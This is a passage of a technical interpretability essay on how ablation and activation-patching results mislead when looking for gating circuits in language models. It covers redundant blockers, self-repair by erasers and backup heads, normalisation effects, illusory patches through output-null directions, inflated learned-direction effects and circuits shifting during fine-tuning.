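Because of superposition, ablating a unit rarely removes exactly one feature. Setting unit 1 to zero erases A and also lowers the readings for B and C from 1 to 0.75. If B were a gate, this ablation would weaken it a little and also remove A, which is unrelated. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers partly because nobody knew how to group neurons into meaningful units, though they expected layers to be too coarse.

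Knowing the features isn't enough if many weak ones do the gating together. Suppose that a signal of 4 faces 20 blockers that each subtract 0.5, so that the output is y = max(0, 4 − 0.5n) with n blockers active:

| Blockers removed | Total inhibition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 0 |
| 13 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 4 |

Removing any one blocker has no effect, so a researcher who tested all 20 one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Removing random groups works little better. If the 20 blockers are among thousands of components, a random half of the components would include 13 or more blockers only about 13% of the time, and removing that half would also damage much of the model.

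The blockers are much easier to find by starting with all of them off and switching them on one at a time. The output starts at 4, and switching on any one blocker lowers it to 3.5. In a real model, this means copying a blocker's activation from a run that withholds the output into a run that gives it. Removing blockers one at a time from the intact state misses them because they form an OR circuit. The evidence carriers in the concept injection experiments may be similar, since no small group of them was essential.

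The best available check is to remove progressively more candidates, plot the output, and compare the curve with one from removing random sets of the same sizes. A flat line followed by a sudden rise suggests redundant blockers, while a steady rise suggests that the candidates' effects add together. If random sets produce the same curve, the cause is probably general damage to the network. Learned masks can help find candidates if researchers fit them several times from different starting values. The final test also needs prompts that were not used to select the candidates.

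### Later components compensate

When a researcher removes a component, later parts of the model often make up some of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this as

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

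The later components don't have to take over the missing job. Suppose that one component adds x to a logit and a later one, an eraser, responds by subtracting 0.7x. Together they contribute 0.3x. Ablating the first component also removes what the eraser was responding to, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A backup component can produce the same result in a different way, by starting to contribute only after the ablation. With x = 10, the two cases are:

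| Mechanism | State of the first component | First component adds | Later component adds | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | Intact | 10 | −7 | 3 |
| Eraser | Ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eraser | Ablated, with the later component held fixed | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Backup | Intact | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Backup | Ablated | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Backup | Ablated, with the later component held fixed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ablation lowers the logit by 3 in both cases, and by 10 when the later component can't respond. We can tell the mechanisms apart only by looking at the later component in the intact model, where an eraser is already subtracting from the logit and a backup is doing nothing. Ablating only the eraser would raise the logit to 10, so a search for inhibitors would find it, but ablating only the backup would have no effect.

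McGrath and colleagues found both mechanisms in a 7-billion-parameter model tested on 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated an attention layer in the middle of the network, the later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. In earlier layers the compensation came mostly from other attention layers, and by layer 23 of 32 it came almost entirely from MLP blocks that stopped erasing. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout teaches models to compensate, but this model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

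Copy suppression is one kind of erasure. McDougall and colleagues ablated the three Name Mover heads in the Mary and John task and measured how much each later head's contribution changed. L10H7 and the other negative head, L11H10, accounted for 39% of the self-repair because they had less of a prediction to suppress.

Backup heads also contributed. These heads attend less to a name when the Name Movers are copying it, so ablating the Name Movers makes the backup heads attend to the name and copy it themselves. Removing the direction for the predicted name from their input made little difference to most of them, so they must respond mainly to other directions, but it isn't clear which.

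The heads that compensate for a removed head may not serve only as backups, since Rushing and Nanda note that the same heads sometimes copy names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. This explanation is speculative, and they haven't seen the same compensation for induction heads.

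Inhibitors can have backups too. When attention head L10H7 suppresses a word, L11H10 has less left to suppress, so ablating L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more. Removing one inhibitor may therefore do little to reduce the total suppression, because another compensates.

### Compensation through normalisation

Some compensation involves no head or neuron. Ablating a head tends to make the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges all the remaining contributions. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect measured with the original divisor, then in a last-layer head with nothing else after it

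Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and the tokens where each head contributes most. They treat this estimate as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise measure of its size. The estimate depends on limiting each measurement to between 0% and 100%, which sets negative values to zero. They also describe the 30% as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity from a share of the head's direct effect.

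The compensation varies a lot between prompts, and sometimes it exceeds the original contribution, so that ablating a helpful head improves the prediction. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP block and, for each of the tokens with the most self-repair, listed the ten neurons that compensated most. No neuron made the list on more than 16% of these tokens. The neuron that compensated most was usually an eraser that subtracted less after the ablation. An average over prompts could easily miss such neurons.

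Holding later components at their original values during an ablation shows how much they compensate for it. But a gate acts through later components, so holding all of them fixed when testing a suspected gate would remove the effect we are looking for. It is better to hold one group at a time, starting with the normalisation, and compare each result with an ordinary ablation. Holding the normalisation fixed would hide the effect of an entropy neuron, which works through it. If a particular head seems to be a backup, we can ablate it together with the original component.

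The effect of ablating a head also depends on what replaces its output. Zero ablation can change the length of the residual stream so much that the correct token's logit rises, even if the head had been supporting that token. Rushing and Nanda saw this in a last-layer head followed only by the normalisation. Replacing the output with activations from other text usually changes the length less.

### A patch through a silent unit

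Compensation can hide a real effect, and patching can create a false one. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network of three units. Given an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output weights are (0, 2, 1). The output is therefore

y = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x.

The first unit carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is always inactive, so the third accounts for all of the input's effect on the output.

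To patch a single direction v of length 1, researchers replace the activity along v and leave the rest alone:

h_patched = h + (v·h_source − v·h)v.

Let the original run have x = 1 and the source run x = 3, so the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). The direction halfway between the first two units is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching along it adds (1, 1, 0) to the original activations:

| What the researcher patches | Activations | Output |
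|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Both of these units, completely | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction halfway between them | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |

Patching along the halfway direction gives exactly the output of the source run, just as patching the third unit does. But it works by activating the second unit, which is inactive for every input. The patch uses the first unit's difference between the runs to change the second unit, which is connected to the output. In an experiment, this could look as if a blocking gate had opened and let information that previously had no effect on the output control it.

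### The same effect in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the Mary and John task, in the layer 8 MLP block, which lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. Earlier work had found that this block contributes very little. Its 3,072 neurons write to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 directions of neural activity are output-null.

They used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction by gradient descent so that patching it produces a desired output. The prompts differed only in which name came first, and the patch was meant to make the model prefer the repeated name. The middle column below gives the share of the logit difference between the names that each patch removed:

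| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its output-null part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

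The learned direction in the MLP block seems to carry nearly half of the information about position. But patching the whole block makes the model slightly more confident in the right name, and removing the direction's output-null part eliminates most of the direction's effect. The output-null part can't affect the output by itself, so its differences between inputs must determine how much the patch changes the other part. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect in the same test, which is good evidence that the model uses it.

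Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. A successful patch in an MLP block is therefore weak evidence that training put anything useful there. They found the same pattern with facts. Learned directions could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they failed without their output-null part, and patching the whole block had a negligible effect.

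### Is the effect an illusion?

We can also describe the toy network by splitting the activity of its first two units into the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2. Patching the first direction raises the output by 2 and patching the second lowers it by 2, so the network appears to have two opposing pathways that normally cancel. On this view, the patch reveals a real pathway because it leaves out the opposing one.

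Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. They consider the second implausible for real models because it would mean that almost every MLP block between two communicating components contains a pair of pathways that cancel perfectly. They also note that the roles of the three toy units depend on the choice of axes, and that a suitable rotation turns the misleading direction into the one the model uses. In a real model, a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP block's activations with the residual stream, so the distinction between used and unused directions is less arbitrary.

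Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. They would read well-supported cases as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion", according to *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026). The two sides disagree partly about what an intervention should explain. A pathway that only an edit can open shows what the network could do, which may matter for controlling it, but doesn't explain why the unedited network withholds an output.

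### Learned directions with inflated effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz ask why a learned part of a model's state often changes the output more than the whole state does. For small changes, the effect of patching a direction d is approximately

e(d) = (d·w)(d·Δ),

where Δ is the difference between the two states and w is how strongly the output responds to each dimension. If we split the state into directions at right angles, their effects add up to that of the whole. One part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back.

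The toy network has Δ = (2, 0, 2) and w = (0, 2, 1), so copying the whole state changes the output by 2. The largest effect of any single direction is

½(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖) = ½(2 + 6.32) = 4.16.

A training method that rewards larger effects will move towards this direction, although the source run never produces such a large output.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models. At the last state before the output, copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the whole input. Directions trained with cross-entropy, the usual objective, typically had 1.64 to 3.00 times that effect, depending on the model. When the researchers changed only the objective, training directions to match the effect of changing the input, the typical error was 3.0%, so the objective must cause most of the excess.

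Inside the six smallest models, copying the learned direction also had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At the verb of a movie review in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole state moved the answer by 9% of the full effect of changing the input, while copying the learned direction moved it by 86%. Much of the learned direction's extra effect came from changes in attention. Holding attention weights fixed removed 58% of the total extra effect but only 10% of the effect of copying whole states.

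At 4,300 sites, the learned direction affected the output although copying the whole state had no significant positive effect. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the input. Learned directions don't usually create large pathways where none existed, but they do so often enough to be a problem for anyone looking for a hidden gate.

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend first copying the whole state at the same site, both alone and together with one other part of the same layer, and using the larger effect as a reference. They then recommend reporting the learned effect as a multiple of this reference and attributing any excess to the training objective. If the reference isn't above zero, they advise against treating the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site. They also recommend repeating the measurement with attention weights held fixed.

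A direction can fail this check without being false, because the check concerns the size of an effect. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated also has a larger effect than the whole state, at 140.7% compared with 123.6%.

The check can also fail for a real gate. Suppose a toy gate computes y = s(1 − g), where s is the signal, g is the blocker, and both are stored at the same site. The original run has s = 0 and g = 0, and the source run has s = 1 and g = 1, so both outputs are 0. Copying the whole site from the source run into the original run gives an output of 0, because g = 1 blocks the signal. Copying only s gives 1. Copying part of the site has a larger effect than copying all of it because the gate works, but the three steps would wrongly treat this as evidence against the site.

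Researchers could settle such a case by looking for an ordinary input in which the signal is present and the suspected gate is inactive. If the model then gives the output through the same direction, the pathway is real. If no input activates that direction, the intervention probably created the effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz do not establish whether inputs can open the routes they found.

### Components that carry a signal and control its release

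A single component can also both carry the signal and control the gate. Suppose a head writes a value a. One later component copies a to the output, and another uses it to set how much of that signal gets through, so y = a × a. Ablating the head removes the signal and closes the gate at the same time. Path patching can separate the two roles by sending a different value to each receiver. The output is 1 if both receivers get 1, and 0 if either gets 0.

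Path patching can't isolate a gate if one neuron both carries the signal and controls whether it gets through. In y = max(0, a − 3), a is the signal, and its value also determines whether y is above zero. No cut through the network separates the signal from its control, so it's more accurate to say that the signal has to pass a threshold than that a separate component gates it.

To show that the pathways are separate, researchers need two results. Changing the signal should change which answer the model gives but not how often it gives one, and changing the gate should do the reverse. These invented numbers show the pattern for reports of an injected concept:

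| Change | Reports an injection | Names the original concept when told there is one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 80% |
| Replace the signal with another concept | 40% | 5% |
| Close the gate | 5% | 80% |
| Ablate a component with both roles | 15% | 40% |

Either result alone isn't enough to identify a gate. Suppose both abilities depend on a single signal, and naming the concept requires a strength of 1 while reporting an injection requires 3. Weakening the signal from 4 to 2 would stop the reports and leave naming intact, just as closing a gate would. It would help to replace the signal with an equally strong one for another concept, and to check that the signal's strength stays the same when the suspected gate closes. The two-by-two interaction should also be present in the logits, because two independent pathways could pass the other tests without one gating the other.

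Existing results on injected concepts do not meet this standard, because the evidence carriers also affect naming and the gate heads in two of three models seem to pass on a little information about position. The single heads proposed as refusal gates have effects so small that the standard would be hard to apply to them.

### Circuits that move during training

Even a clear separation in one version of a model may not hold in the next. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while fine-tuning the models on example answers. At each step, they patched the connections between components to measure each one's effect on the logits, then calculated

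distance = Σ |effect now − effect at the start|,

scaled to make tasks comparable. Attention components consistently changed more than MLP components. In Mistral, the distances in their units were 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLP blocks on a task about continuing repeated text, and 1.15 and 0.46 on a task about facts. Many of the important components changed even on a pronoun task that the model had already answered with over 85% accuracy.

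The distance doesn't by itself show that a circuit has moved. If two connections have effects of 3 and 1, doubling both gives a distance of 4, and so does swapping them. The measurements are also noisier for attention, where the movement seems greatest. Circuits computed from two random samples of the repeated-text data had a rank correlation of 0.66 for attention, compared with 0.85 for MLP blocks. Some of the apparent movement in attention could therefore be sampling error.

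Before training, Chen and colleagues located the 800 components most important for arithmetic, then trained only those. This worked no better than training 800 random components. Choosing components from the circuit found after ordinary fine-tuning worked considerably better, so the components that mattered before training were a poor guide to which ones the trained model would use.

Training might also separate roles that one component used to combine. Chen and colleagues suggest this, although their results don't show a shared component splitting in two. They found that attention circuits changed more when the tasks in the training mix shared more components with the main task. The distance, which measures this change, was 1.44 with 5.9% of components in conflict and 1.67 with 15.6%. However, they increased the overlap mostly by adding tasks, which also increased the distance in another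 experiment. Only the two mixes with the most overlap had the same number of tasks. From the lower-overlap mix to the higher, the distance rose for attention but fell slightly for MLP blocks.

Chen and colleagues mainly studied supervised fine-tuning, but they also experimented with making a model unlearn a task and with editing facts. Their results may not apply to preference training, which seems to matter for reports of injected concepts. Another study found that entropy neurons stayed largely unchanged after instruction training. These are MLP neurons, so this fits the finding that MLP blocks change less.

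A researcher who finds a gate in a base model should search for it again in the chat model, because testing only the old location can't distinguish a gate that has disappeared from one that has moved. Searching both models with the same prompts, and repeating each search on a second sample, would show how much of the apparent movement is noise.
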